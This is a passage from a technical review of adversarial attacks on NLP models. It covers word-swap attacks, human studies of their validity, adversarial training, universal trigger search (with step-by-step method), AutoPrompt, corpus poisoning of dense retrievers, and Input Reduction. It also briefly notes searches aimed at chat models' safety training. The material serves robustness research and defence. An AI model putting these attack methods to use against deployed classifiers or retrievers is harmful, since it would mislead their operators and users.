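The word-similarity threshold accounted for most of the fall. Removing it brought the success rate on Yelp back up to 74.6%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 5.8%. HotFlip's threshold of 0.8 lies between those of the two versions of TextFooler, but the thresholds are only loosely comparable because Morris and colleagues measured similarity in embeddings adjusted to push antonyms apart. The success rates under strict constraints are of the same order, at 2% for HotFlip against Kim's network and 5% to 14% for strict TextFooler against BERT on reviews.

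Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, estimated that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning. They ran four word-swap attacks on BERT, using news articles and Yelp reviews. For each attack, crowd workers rated 100 swaps, shown with a few words of context, on a scale from 1 to 7. With TextFooler, 24% of the swaps scored above 5 ("somewhat agree" that the meaning survives). BAE takes its replacements from a language model's predictions for a hidden word, which may fit the sentence but often mean something else. Only 3% of its swaps scored above 5.

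An attack usually changes several words, so Hauser and colleagues called it valid only if every swap in it is valid. If q is the share of valid swaps and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, the share of valid attacks is about

Σ p(i) · qⁱ

If q, the chance that a single swap is valid, is 0.24, an attack with three swaps has a 1.4% chance of being valid. Averaging over the actual numbers of swaps gives about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE.

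The formula treats swaps as independent, which they aren't. Hauser and colleagues argue that the estimate favours the attacks, since people are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes even if each change would pass by itself. But the standard is also very strict, because one slightly wrong word in a long review makes the whole attack invalid, even if it wouldn't change anyone's mind about whether the reviewer liked the restaurant.

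TextFooler checks each new version of a text against the previous version instead of the original, so the meaning can drift a little with every swap. When Hauser and colleagues made it compare against the original, at the same thresholds, its success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news and from 90% to 49% on Yelp. They also found that the typical replacement was a rare word. In the news data, the median word that TextFooler removed occurred 736 times in the training set, and the median word that it inserted occurred 18 times. These attacks work partly because BERT's fine-tuning data contains too few examples of some words.

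Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the largest human study, with 378 participants and more than 3,000 texts. They tested nine word-level attacks on sentiment classifiers, using texts of at most 50 words, but left out HotFlip because the available version did not work with recent BERT-based models. Participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of the adversarial texts and 88.78% of the original texts. The paper's main figure is the 28.14% of adversarial texts that people would put in a different class, but the attacks account for about 17 points of this, since participants also disagreed with some of the original labels.

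The average hides large differences between attacks. These are four of the nine, with the original texts for comparison.

| Texts | Method | Correct label from people | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Language model proposes words | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| PSO | Particle swarm search | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| TextFooler | Near-synonyms, greedy search | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA | Faster genetic algorithm | 84.2% | 46.5% |
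| Originals | None | 88.8% | 21.4% |

BAE's 55.4% is close to guessing between two labels, so it often destroys the evidence a person would need. TextFooler's 85.9% is not significantly different from the figure for untouched text. Hauser and colleagues would count about 4% of TextFooler's attacks as valid, but they asked about the meaning of each phrase, while Dyrmishi and colleagues asked for the label. Replacing "ride" with "motorbike" ruins the phrase without changing whether the review is positive. When Dyrmishi and colleagues asked participants directly about meaning, TextFooler also scored low, at 2.47 out of 4.

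For sentiment classification, the more relevant test seems to be whether people still give the same label. TextFooler does much better on this test than its critics suggest, but BAE does not. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) also reports that most attacks fool their target classifiers but often produce unnatural language and fail to preserve the original label. Some researchers have stopped using word swaps for this reason. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), which studies the text encoder of an image-and-text model, cites a finding that 56.5% of one attack's outputs changed the meaning, and uses character edits instead.

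### When a visible edit is a fair test

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that an attack must also look natural. Fake news and phishing emails have to get past a filter and then persuade a human reader, so they fail if the text looks machine-altered. Most of the attacks do badly by this standard, since participants judged 60.33% of the adversarial texts to be computer-altered.

But some attacks work even if readers notice the changes. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone distributing an illegal PDF, whose readers know it has been altered and don't mind as long as they can read it. A developer testing a classifier may not be concerned with human readers. Zhang and colleagues accept conspicuous errors in adversarial text only when the purpose is to make the model more robust, which is the aim of much of the research. Dyrmishi and colleagues themselves say that the right criteria depend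 on the threat, and ask researchers to state which system they have in mind.

A robustness test therefore needs the correct label to stay the same, even if the change to the text is visible. "MooP" is an obvious error, but the article about Soweto is still world news, so the classifier is clearly wrong to call it science. With word swaps, the correct label is often in doubt. Recent studies of larger classifiers tend to avoid this problem by leaving the original text unchanged and adding tokens to the end. A spam email is still spam when ten tokens of gibberish follow it, even though it looks absurd.

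### Training on adversarial examples

The obvious defence is to add adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels. HotFlip is fast enough to create new ones for every training batch as the model changes. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared this with two alternatives on the full AG's News test set, using only character flips. One adds noise to the character embeddings in the direction that raises the loss, without producing real text. The other trains on random character changes.

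| Training method | Error on clean articles | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Noise added to embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| HotFlip examples | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip examples gave the best result in both columns and reduced the error on clean articles by 0.62 percentage points, or about 47 of the 7,600 test articles. Training on random changes gave almost no defence and slightly increased the error on clean text.

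The attack still works 69% of the time after adversarial training. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the attacks used in training and in testing. The training attack changes 20% of the characters but makes all its flips at once, so it misses combinations of edits that the test attack's beam search can find. Computer vision researchers had also found that the strongest attacks are too slow to train on and that they break models trained on weaker ones.

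Word swaps have a worse record as training data. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* reports that training on the genetic attack's output did not make models more robust. Morris and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 9,595 sentences plus 7,382 TextFooler examples. In a separate run, they instead added the 825 examples that the strict version produced. Neither run made BERT significantly harder to attack, and the TextFooler examples slightly lowered its accuracy on ordinary text. This contradicted what Jin and colleagues had reported.

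Hauser and colleagues had more success with a faster method that doesn't run an attack. During training, they used gradients to pick out the important words in each text, replaced up to 40% of the words with random neighbours in embedding space, and trained on both versions. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 52% on news and from 90% to 30% on Yelp, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Generating real adversarial examples throughout training worked better on news (35%) but worse on Yelp (60%), and took 160 hours on the news data, compared with under six for the random replacements. They stopped the Yelp run early because of the computation it required, so the Yelp comparison is a little unfair. A further step, which classifies eight randomly altered copies of each text and combines the results, brought every attack's success rate below 5%. However, they applied this step to adversarial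 texts that the attacks had already produced, so an attacker who could query the whole system might do better.

The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy also varies, so HotFlip's small gain on clean news articles may not carry over to other datasets. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) covers BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for toxic comments, trained on one adversarial comment for every three clean ones. On ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated statements, this training raised accuracy on adversarial comments by 45.3 points for BERT and 58.9 for RoBERTa. On the Jigsaw dataset, it lowered clean accuracy by 6.1 and 10.9 points, respectively.

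### Classifiers built from language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) report the most thorough test of larger classifiers in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They turned language models into classifiers by replacing the output layer and fine-tuning on 20,000 examples per task. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The six tasks were detecting spam, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, choosing which of two conversations showed the more helpful assistant, choosing which showed the more harmless one, and two artificial tasks, one of which was deciding whether two passwords match.

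Howe and colleagues mainly used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a descendant of HotFlip. GCG uses gradients to shortlist token swaps, then tests them on the model. The attack adds ten tokens to the end of a text and optimises them separately for each example. It succeeds if the classifier was right before the attack and wrong afterwards. In the two artificial tasks, the model is instructed to ignore anything after the second word or password, so the added tokens cannot change the correct answer. For the other tasks, Howe and colleagues checked a random sample by hand.

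Larger models were often harder to fool, but not reliably so. On film reviews, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference when the task was to say which of two words is longer. For Qwen2.5, it helped somewhat on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam. High accuracy on clean text is no guarantee either, since even the smallest models labelled at least 98% of ordinary emails correctly. (The success rates are not comparable between tasks, because Howe and colleagues adjusted the strength of the attack to avoid results near 0% or 100%.)

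Adversarial training affected robustness much more than model size did. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model to get 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text usually held steady or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but more computation overall, because each round required more.

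This is far better than the 69% Ebrahimi and colleagues were left with. One likely reason is that Howe and colleagues trained on the full attack instead of a faster, weaker version, and the resulting robustness also held against a stronger version of the same attack. Another is that their attack was easier to defend against, because the GCG tokens always appeared at the end of the text, while HotFlip can change characters anywhere in an article. When Howe and colleagues moved the tokens to 90% of the way through the text, the larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness on spam and the smaller ones kept less. When the tokens came at the start, no model was reliably protected. The models may have partly learned to give less weight to the last few tokens.

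Training on random tokens again had little effect. It reduced GCG's success rate from above 95% to below 75% against small models, and by less against larger ones.

An attacker can also use more computation. At every model size Howe and colleagues studied, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate with less than double the computation. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less computation than attack if the trend continues, but this extrapolates from models much smaller than today's leading systems.

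The computation needed to generate the attacks is the main obstacle to training on them, and it has led researchers back to adding noise. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal vectors instead of searching for real tokens. It resembles the embedding noise that HotFlip outperformed in 2017, but works at deeper layers. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that finding the worst disturbance still takes about two-thirds of the computation. For classifiers built from language models, they cut the computation per training step by an average of 29.6%, partly by finding the disturbance on a pruned copy of the model, with what they call a moderate loss of robustness. They also found that correcting only the last token's internal vector gives little protection against added tokens, because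 attention carries the disturbance forward from earlier tokens.

The most direct recent use of HotFlip is on models that score texts instead of labelling them. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked search models and the reward models used to train chatbots. A token-swap attack succeeds when an irrelevant passage ranks first or a rejected answer outscores the preferred one, so nobody has to judge whether a sentence has kept its meaning. Tamber et al. found that training against one kind of attack often fails to protect against others. Resistance to token swaps did not protect well against inserted sentences, and a combination of methods, including HotFlip swaps, gave stronger protection. Their attacks could test 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps. They found that a model can look much more robust than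 it is when attacks use fewer candidates or steps.

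## Universal triggers and later gradient-guided search

HotFlip has to find new swaps for every text it attacks. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng et al., 2019) uses the same gradient estimate to search for a universal trigger, one short token sequence that pushes a model towards a chosen output on many inputs. The search requires white-box access to the model, but anyone can then paste the trigger in front of a new text without that access.

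### How the search works

A trigger leaves the original text alone and adds tokens at the front or the end. The search looks for the trigger t with the lowest average loss for the wanted label ỹ,

E[L(ỹ, f(t; x))]

where x is a text from the dataset and (t; x) is the trigger followed by that text. To turn positive reviews negative, the attacker collects positive reviews and sets ỹ to "negative". The search then goes as follows:

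1. Choose a length for the trigger and fill it with placeholders, such as "the the the".
2. Put the trigger in front of every text in a batch, run the model forwards and backwards, and average the gradient at each trigger position over the batch.
3. At each position, rank the whole vocabulary by HotFlip's estimate, (e_b − e_a) · ḡ, where ḡ is now the average gradient. Shortlist the k tokens with the largest estimated fall in the loss.
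4. Working from left to right, run the model on the shortlisted tokens and keep the sequences with the lowest actual loss, as many as the beam width allows.
5. Repeat with new batches until the trigger stops improving.

The averaging in step 2 is the main change from a targeted HotFlip attack. Suppose the toy classifier's batch consists of "great film", "a great film" and "not a boring film", all of which it labels positive. The gradient of the score z is (1, −4.2) for the first two and (−1, 3.8) for the third, so the average is (0.33, −1.53). If the placeholder is "a", whose embedding is zero, replacing it with "not" should lower the average score by 1.53, and replacing it with "boring" should lower it by 0.67. The search picks "not", which makes two of the reviews negative and the third even more positive, with a score of 6.0. (It is a poor adversarial trigger, since "not a great film"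 really is negative.)

Wallace and colleagues found that testing more candidates at each position greatly improved the results. Beam search made little or no difference for classifiers but helped substantially on question answering. Their word-level sentiment attack used 20 candidates and a beam size of one. Restarting the search several times produced triggers with similar losses, so a model can have many effective triggers.

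### Sentiment and entailment

The sentiment attack targeted an LSTM that labelled sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with 86.4% accuracy. Wallace and colleagues banned sentiment words from the trigger, because putting "amazing" in front of a negative review changes the review's meaning. The search found "zoning tapping fiennes" for positive reviews, which cut accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky" for negative reviews, which cut accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. On positive reviews, accuracy fell to 46% with a one-word trigger and to 13% with a ten-word trigger.

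Wallace and colleagues also attacked textual entailment models, which read a premise and a hypothesis and decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The pairs came from SNLI, a large dataset. Each trigger was a single word added before the hypothesis. The search averaged the gradients of two models, ESIM and DA, and did not use the third, DA-ELMo. These are the accuracies before and after adding the first trigger word they list for each label.

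| Correct label | Trigger | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo (not used in search) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | nobody | 89.49% → 0.03% | 89.46% → 0.15% | 90.88% → 0.50% |
| Neutral | nobody | 84.62% → 0.53% | 79.71% → 8.45% | 83.04% → 13.61% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 86.31% → 73.31% | 84.80% → 70.93% | 85.17% → 60.67% |

The triggers transferred well to DA-ELMo. Its average accuracy loss over five trigger words was larger on entailment and contradiction than that of either model used in the search, though on neutral pairs it was smaller than ESIM's. This is a fairly easy test of transfer, since DA-ELMo has the same design as DA with different embeddings, and all three models were trained on the same dataset.

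Some of these predictions are also arguably correct, since a reader who took "nobody" as part of the hypothesis might call it a contradiction too. That argument doesn't apply to "championship", which reduced DA's accuracy on entailment to 0.06%.

### What the triggers revealed about the data

Crowd workers wrote SNLI's hypotheses, and some words ended up much more common under one label than under the others. Researchers call such accidental clues artefacts. Pointwise mutual information measures how strongly a word goes with a label:

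PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label))]

The pointwise mutual information between a word and a label is zero when the two are independent and positive when they occur together more often than chance. When Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in SNLI's hypotheses by this measure, "nobody" came first for contradiction, and all ten of the trigger words they list for that label were above the 97th percentile. The triggers for entailment fit this pattern less well, with "conspicuous" at only the 22nd percentile.

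They then tested the reverse, using words with a high PMI for contradiction as triggers without running a search. Putting "no", "tv" or "naked" in front of a hypothesis reduced DA's accuracy on entailment to between 1% and 4%. So an attacker with the training data could find a strong trigger by counting words.

Triggers rarely turned neutral or contradictory pairs into entailment. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the premise and hypothesis share many words. A fixed trigger can't exploit this bias because its words can't overlap with every premise.

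Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeated some of these attacks in a small project, *Universal Adversarial Triggers*. On SNLI, the best of a set of randomly sampled words, "sisters", reduced accuracy on entailment from 91.0% to 0.6%, and the gradient search's word, "mars", reduced it to 0.1%. The model was so sensitive to single words that the gradient was hardly needed. After removing stop words and common words such as "film", they also found that "comedy" was among the three most frequent words in the treebank's positive reviews, which may partly explain "comedy comedy blutarsky".

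Word associations explain less about question answering. Wallace and colleagues added triggers to the paragraphs of SQuAD, a dataset in which the model has to find the answer to a question in a paragraph. For "where" questions, they chose "new york" as the wrong answer and used the search to choose the words around it. The model under attack then answered "new york" to 46.7% of those questions, compared with 16.9% when they added only "new york". Surrounding "new york" with high-PMI words worked only slightly better than adding it alone.

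A better explanation is that the model looks for an answer of the right type. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, the triggers worked on every "who", "when" and "where" question and on 96% of "why" questions. The rest of the question had evidently given some protection, though often not enough.

### Why triggers read as nonsense

The search scores each word only by its effect on the classifier, so it finds readable phrases only by chance. Banning sentiment words removes many of the readable phrases that would work, and the words that remain tend to be rare. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, calculated that the words in "zoning tapping fiennes" have an average frequency of 14 in the treebank, compared with 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews, so a simple frequency check would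 catch this trigger.

Song and colleagues looked for more natural triggers using a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. The search adjusts the numbers instead of the words. Because the numbers can change by small amounts, the search can follow the gradient directly. It adds the phrase to a batch of texts, computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the numbers, and moves the numbers in the direction that raises the loss. The numbers must stay within a fixed distance of their starting values, because the generator produces poor English if they stray too far.

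They ran this search from 256 starting points and chose the trigger with the lowest value of

m₁ + 0.05 m₂

where m₁ is the classifier's accuracy with the trigger and m₂ is GPT-2's average loss per token, which is higher for less likely text. The results below are classifier accuracies with eight-word triggers, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Texts | No trigger | Natural trigger | Trigger from Wallace and colleagues' method |
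|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 89.00% | 26.95% | 15.51% |
| Negative reviews | 82.57% | 8.55% | 2.85% |
| SNLI entailment | 89.76% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| SNLI neutral | 86.52% | 3.26% | 0.00% |
| SNLI contradiction | 79.83% | 26.78% | 23.02% |

The natural triggers are weaker on sentiment but nearly as strong on SNLI. When people compared the triggers alone, they chose the new method's as more natural 78% of the time and the older method's 11% of the time. But when people judged texts individually, they called only 44% of those from the new method natural, compared with 23% for the older method and 83% for real text. The natural trigger for positive reviews, for example, was "the accident forced the empty windows shut down".

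A fluent trigger can also change the correct label, which the accuracies don't show. The natural trigger for neutral pairs in SNLI was "the man drowned in hospital and died in", and a hypothesis that begins with a death may well contradict its premise. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes the same problem in fact-checking, where the strongest one-word triggers from a HotFlip search were often negations such as "not" and "nowhere", which reverse the claim and make the new prediction correct.

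Arockiaraj and colleagues report readable triggers that cut accuracy on positive reviews to 4%, but this isn't good evidence that a trigger can be both fluent and strong. They filtered candidates by part of speech and penalised phrases that GPT-2 found unlikely, but did not ban sentiment words. One of their triggers is "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and a classifier that labels a review negative when it contains that phrase is arguably right. In their three-word baselines, sampling random words and keeping the most effective ones reduced accuracy to 11.3%, close to the 8.6% from the gradient search. They also give inconsistent figures for adversarial training, with accuracy under attack rising from 12% to 48% in the abstract but starting from 3% in the results table.

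### AutoPrompt

The same search can also make a model's correct answers more likely. *AutoPrompt* uses it to study what language models have learned before fine-tuning. Models such as BERT can fill in a missing word, so to classify a review's sentiment, AutoPrompt gives the model the review followed by trigger words and a blank. The probability of the label "positive" is the total probability the model assigns to a small set of words associated with that label. The search chooses trigger words that raise the probability of the correct label across many training examples.

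On the sentiment treebank, AutoPrompt raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 85.2% with a hand-written prompt to 91.4%, compared with 96.7% after fine-tuning. It raised BERT's accuracy from 63.2% to 82.3%. The prompts it found are no more readable than the attack triggers. The best one for RoBERTa had "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank.

AutoPrompt can also improve tests of a model's factual knowledge. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* that a prompt gives only a lower bound on this knowledge, because a model may have learned a fact and still fail on one wording of the question. By finding better prompts, they raised accuracy on LAMA, a set of facts with the answers left blank, from 31.1% to 39.6%. AutoPrompt reached 43.3% with BERT, using a single prompt for each type of fact.

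The gains were uneven. Accuracy rose from 0.75% with the hand-written prompt to 55.42% for the type of music an artist plays, but fell from 73.93% to 40.17% for what a city is the capital of. Some of the improvement may not reflect the model's knowledge, because the search uses up to 1,000 known facts of each type and can learn which answers are common. *AutoPrompt* keeps proper nouns and the training answers out of the prompts for this reason, but acknowledges that when the training data is unbalanced, the prompts often just make the most common label more likely.

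### Training data for dialogue systems

A dialogue system for booking travel has to work out whether a user wants, say, a flight or a fare, and recognise requests it doesn't handle. Examples of unsupported requests are expensive to collect, so Choi and colleagues generate them with OutFlip, a reversed version of HotFlip that replaces the most important word in an ordinary request.

If the classifier misidentifies the most important word, OutFlip can replace an unimportant one and leave a valid request. OutFlip therefore uses a sentence only if its most important word is one of the five most often ranked most important for the same intent. Choi and colleagues checked 200 generated sentences by hand and found 186 correct. Twelve of the 14 errors came from badly chosen important words. In one of the other two, OutFlip changed "the cheapest round trip fare" to "the cheapest round trip airplane",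 turning a question about fares into a valid question about flights.

Choi and colleagues tested OutFlip by hiding some intents during training and treating them as unknown. On SNIPS, an English dataset, with only a quarter of the intents known, OutFlip reached an F1 score of 79, compared with about 70 for the best earlier method. With three-quarters known, the advantage was less than one point. On a Korean dataset with three-quarters known, OutFlip scored about four points below the best alternative. OutFlip relies on word embeddings to find dissimilar words, and they attribute the weaker result to the Korean embeddings, which did much worse than the English ones on an analogy test. The generated sentences also helped other models. Adding them to BERT's training data raised its score on SNIPS from 35 to about 74 with a quarter of the intents known.

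### Search engines and newer classifiers

Much of the recent work with HotFlip concerns search. In corpus poisoning, an attacker plants passages that a dense retriever returns for many unrelated queries. The whole passage acts as a universal trigger, and the queries take the place of the batch of texts. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, cut the time needed to generate one 50-token passage from four hours to 15 minutes. These retrievers score a passage by the dot product of its vector with the query's vector, so the average score over a batch of queries equals the score for the average query:

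(1/|Q|) Σ E(q) · E(a) = Ē(Q) · E(a)

Here E(q) and E(a) are the vectors for a query and the planted passage, and Ē(Q) is the average query vector. The attacker can compute Ē(Q) in advance, so each step needs one gradient instead of one for every query.

The attack's success depended heavily on the retriever. With 50 planted passages among 2.7 million, at least one appeared in the top 20 results for 99% of test queries on Contriever, but for only 12% on one version of DPR. Scoring by dot product favors long vectors. In a separate test on a smaller collection, the planted passages had vectors about five times as long as normal ones in Contriever, but only 8% longer in Dragon+, a newer and more robust retriever.

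Passages made for one retriever almost never worked on another, and most transfer rates were 0%. On SNLI, by contrast, "nobody" fooled all three models. A plausible reason is that the SNLI triggers exploited a flaw in the training data the models shared, while the planted passages exploited peculiarities of a single model.

In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) attacked rankers, which reorder retrieved results. They took the word closest in meaning to the whole query and inserted it into a document. They used gradient norms to pick 20 candidate positions, then kept the one that raised the document's score most. On a BERT ranker, this improved the document's rank in up to 91% of cases, by 13 places on average. PRADA, an older attack, succeeded 97% of the time and gained 18 places, but changed 12% of the document's tokens, compared with about 1.5% for the one-word attack.

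The 91% success rate counts any rise in rank, even though a document that gains a word central to the query may deserve to move up a little. Inserting the word at the start, with no gradient, worked 57% of the time. Some of the difference must come from testing 20 positions instead of one, so the result doesn't show how much the gradient contributed. Defences for rankers are also appearing, including *RobustMask* (2025), which uses random masking and aims to guarantee robustness against a limited number of word substitutions.

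Researchers have used the same kind of search against the safety training of chat models. For classification, the newest evidence comes from *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026), which used a search without gradients. It studied Jev, a commercial model that answers a developer's question about a text by giving a probability for each allowed answer. With access to only those probabilities, the search found one short phrase per dataset that changed the decision on an average of 43% of unseen documents, with results from 10% to 67% across ten document datasets.

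A phrase found on one task also worked on 90% to 100% of the documents in five others. A universal trigger for an ordinary classifier affects one task, but Jev uses the same model for every question, so a weakness found through one application can affect the rest. Jev also answers in about 0.3 seconds, so it is practical to test thousands of candidates directly, without much need for a gradient to narrow them down.

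## How Input Reduction removes words

HotFlip and the trigger searches look for words that change a prediction. Input Reduction looks for words that make no difference to it and deletes them one at a time. Feng and colleagues designed it to test explanations that highlight a text's most important words. If the importance scores are right, deleting the lowest-scoring words should leave the important ones. The procedure has five steps:

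1. Run the model on the full text and record the label it predicts.
2. Score every word by its importance to that label.
3. Delete the word with the lowest score.
4. Run the model on the shorter text. If the label is the same, go back to step 2.
5. If the label has changed, restore the last deleted word and return the result, which is the reduced input.

Input Reduction uses only the label the model predicted, not the correct label, so it can run on unlabelled text and on texts the model misclassifies. HotFlip needs the correct label to define its loss. Because the predicted label doesn't change during reduction, the model's accuracy on reduced inputs always equals its accuracy on the originals. High accuracy on reduced inputs is therefore no evidence that the remaining words justify the label.

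### Scoring the words

The score in step 2 is leave-one-out importance, g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ), where x is the text that remains after earlier removals. Words with negative scores lower the model's confidence, and Input Reduction removes them first.

The search recomputes the scores after every deletion, so reducing a 300-word review to one word could take about 45,000 forward passes if the scores were exact. Feng and colleagues instead use gradient-times-embedding importance, eᵢ · ∇f(eᵢ), which estimates the effect of replacing the word's embedding eᵢ with zeros. One backward pass computes the gradients for all the words, and the next round of scoring reuses the forward pass that checks the label in step 4. The 300-word review then takes about 300 forward and 300 backward passes.

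Deleting a word differs slightly from setting its embedding to zero, because the words after it move up one place. Feng and colleagues report that the approximation removed the same words as an exhaustive search, but they give no figures. A bad estimate can make the search delete the wrong word or stop too early, but it can't produce a reduced input with a different label, because step 4 runs the model on the actual text.

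Deleting all the low-scoring words at once can change the label even when every score is exact, though it would be faster. The toy classifier gives "a boring, boring film" a score of −3.6. Removing either "boring" raises the score to −1.6 and leaves the label negative, but removing both raises it to 0.4 and makes the label positive. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about explanations in general, that two features may each be irrelevant alone but critical together.

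### What counts as the same prediction

A classifier's prediction is unchanged as long as the same label has the highest probability, though its confidence may fall considerably. With three labels, confidence could in principle drop to just over a third.

Question answering needs a different rule for deciding whether the prediction has changed. Feng and colleagues required their SQuAD model to choose exactly the same span, so an answer that grew by one word would count as a change. The model predicts the answer's start and end separately, then chooses the span with the highest product of the two probabilities. Their third task, besides SQuAD and SNLI, was answering questions about pictures.

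All three tasks have paired inputs. Feng and colleagues shortened only the question or the hypothesis and left the paragraph, premise or picture intact. In SQuAD the answer is part of the paragraph, so cutting the paragraph could remove the answer. Earlier work had shown that a model can learn SNLI without the premises, and that the pictures matter surprisingly little in training for visual question answering. Reducing a premise to nothing would therefore have been less surprising than reducing a hypothesis to nothing.

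Paired inputs also make a bad reduction easy to recognise. One question, "What color is the flower?", shrank to "flower?" while the answer stayed "yellow". It's obvious that a person would need more of the question than that. (They also tried sentiment analysis and quiz questions, with similar results.)

### Reducing "not a boring film"

The toy classifier labels "not a boring film" positive, with a score of 2.2. Each word's importance below is how much the score falls when that word is removed. Ranking the words by the fall in probability gives the same order.

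| Text | Score | Probability of "positive" | Importances | Word to delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not a boring film | 2.2 | 0.900 | not 3.8, boring 2.0, a 0, film −0.1 | film |
| not a boring | 2.3 | 0.909 | not 4.0, boring 2.0, a 0 | a |
| not boring | 2.3 | 0.909 | not 4.0, boring 2.0 | boring |
| not | 0.3 | 0.574 | | |

The gradient-times-embedding scores are exactly the same here. On the full review, the gradient of the score is (−1, 3.8), and its dot product with the embedding of "boring", (−2, 0), is 2.0.

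Each deletion followed the rule and the label never changed, yet the result explains nothing to a reader. "Not boring" would have been a good explanation of the prediction, but the procedure has no reason to stop there. What keeps the label positive at the end isn't even the word "not". It is the classifier's slight lean towards "positive", which gives a blank review the same score of 0.3. Someone who saw "not" highlighted as the reason for a positive label might conclude that the classifier treats it as praise. (The search could delete "not" as well, so a program needs a rule to keep at least one word.)

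In this example, the drop in confidence from 0.909 to 0.574 indicates that the last deletion removed something important. A real model's confidence often stays high on the reduced input, so it doesn't show that an important word is gone.

### Why the result may not be the shortest

Feng and colleagues wanted the shortest reduced inputs they could find, since these are potentially the most meaningless, so they added a beam search. At each step it can delete any of the k least important words, where k is the beam width, and it carries several shortened texts forward. For a text that currently has L words, the width is

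max(1, min(k, L − 3))

With k = 5, the beam width is five for texts of eight words or more. Below eight words, it shrinks by one with each deletion, and from four words down the search is greedy again. A k of five was chosen because wider beams gave comparable results. A beam would not change the reduction of "not a boring film" because the text has only four words.

Even with a beam, the search can miss the shortest input that keeps the label. The toy classifier labels "a boring film, not a great, great film" negative, with a score of −1.9. The "not" reverses "boring" too, so deleting "boring" lowers the score to −3.9, and Input Reduction deletes it first. It eventually reaches "not great", at −1.7, where deleting either word would change the label. But "boring" alone also scores −1.7, so one word would have been enough to keep the review negative.

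No series of single deletions can reduce the input to "boring" alone while keeping the label at every step, because deleting "not" or either "great" while "boring" remains turns the prediction positive. A wider beam would therefore fail in the same way.

Boumazouza and colleagues call a set minimal if no single feature can be removed, and minimum if no smaller set exists. In the example, "not great" is minimal and "boring" is minimum. Input Reduction guarantees a minimal result only when there are two labels and the importances are exact. In that case, if deleting the least important word takes the confidence below one half, deleting any other word takes it at least as low. With three labels, deleting the least important word might leave the predicted label at 0.40, behind another at 0.45, while deleting a more important word leaves it at 0.38, ahead of the other two at 0.31 each. The search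 would stop even though it could have deleted the more important word without changing the prediction.

There is probably no fast method that always finds the smallest set of words. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that the problem is NP-complete for networks with a common type of activation function, even if checking a set takes only one run of the model. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case. The paper also proves that it is NP-hard to guarantee a set within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest size, for n features and any ε above zero. Returning the whole text is never worse than a factor of n, so a fast method can guarantee little more than that. These results concern the worst case, and a greedy search may do far better on ordinary reviews.

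### Sufficient input subsets

Several other methods look for a small set of words that is sufficient for a prediction, but they differ in how they treat the remaining words. Bassan, Eliav and Gur distinguish three approaches: setting the remaining words to a fixed baseline, sampling them at random, and requiring the prediction to hold for every value they could take within some range. Input Reduction deletes them, which is closest to using a baseline.

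Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, also remove the least important word at each step, but they replace it with the average embedding instead of deleting it. The final set of words must keep the model's output at or above a threshold τ chosen by the user. The search continues after the output falls below τ until it has masked every word, then restores the words in reverse order until the output reaches τ again. The output can fall below τ and recover as more words are masked, so stopping at the first fall would miss smaller sets of words that still reach τ.

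The result is a sufficient input subset. The method then masks that subset and searches the remaining words for another, repeating this until the words left no longer support the decision. In one beer review it found three separate subsets, each sufficient for a favourable prediction about the aroma, whereas Input Reduction would return only one reduced input.

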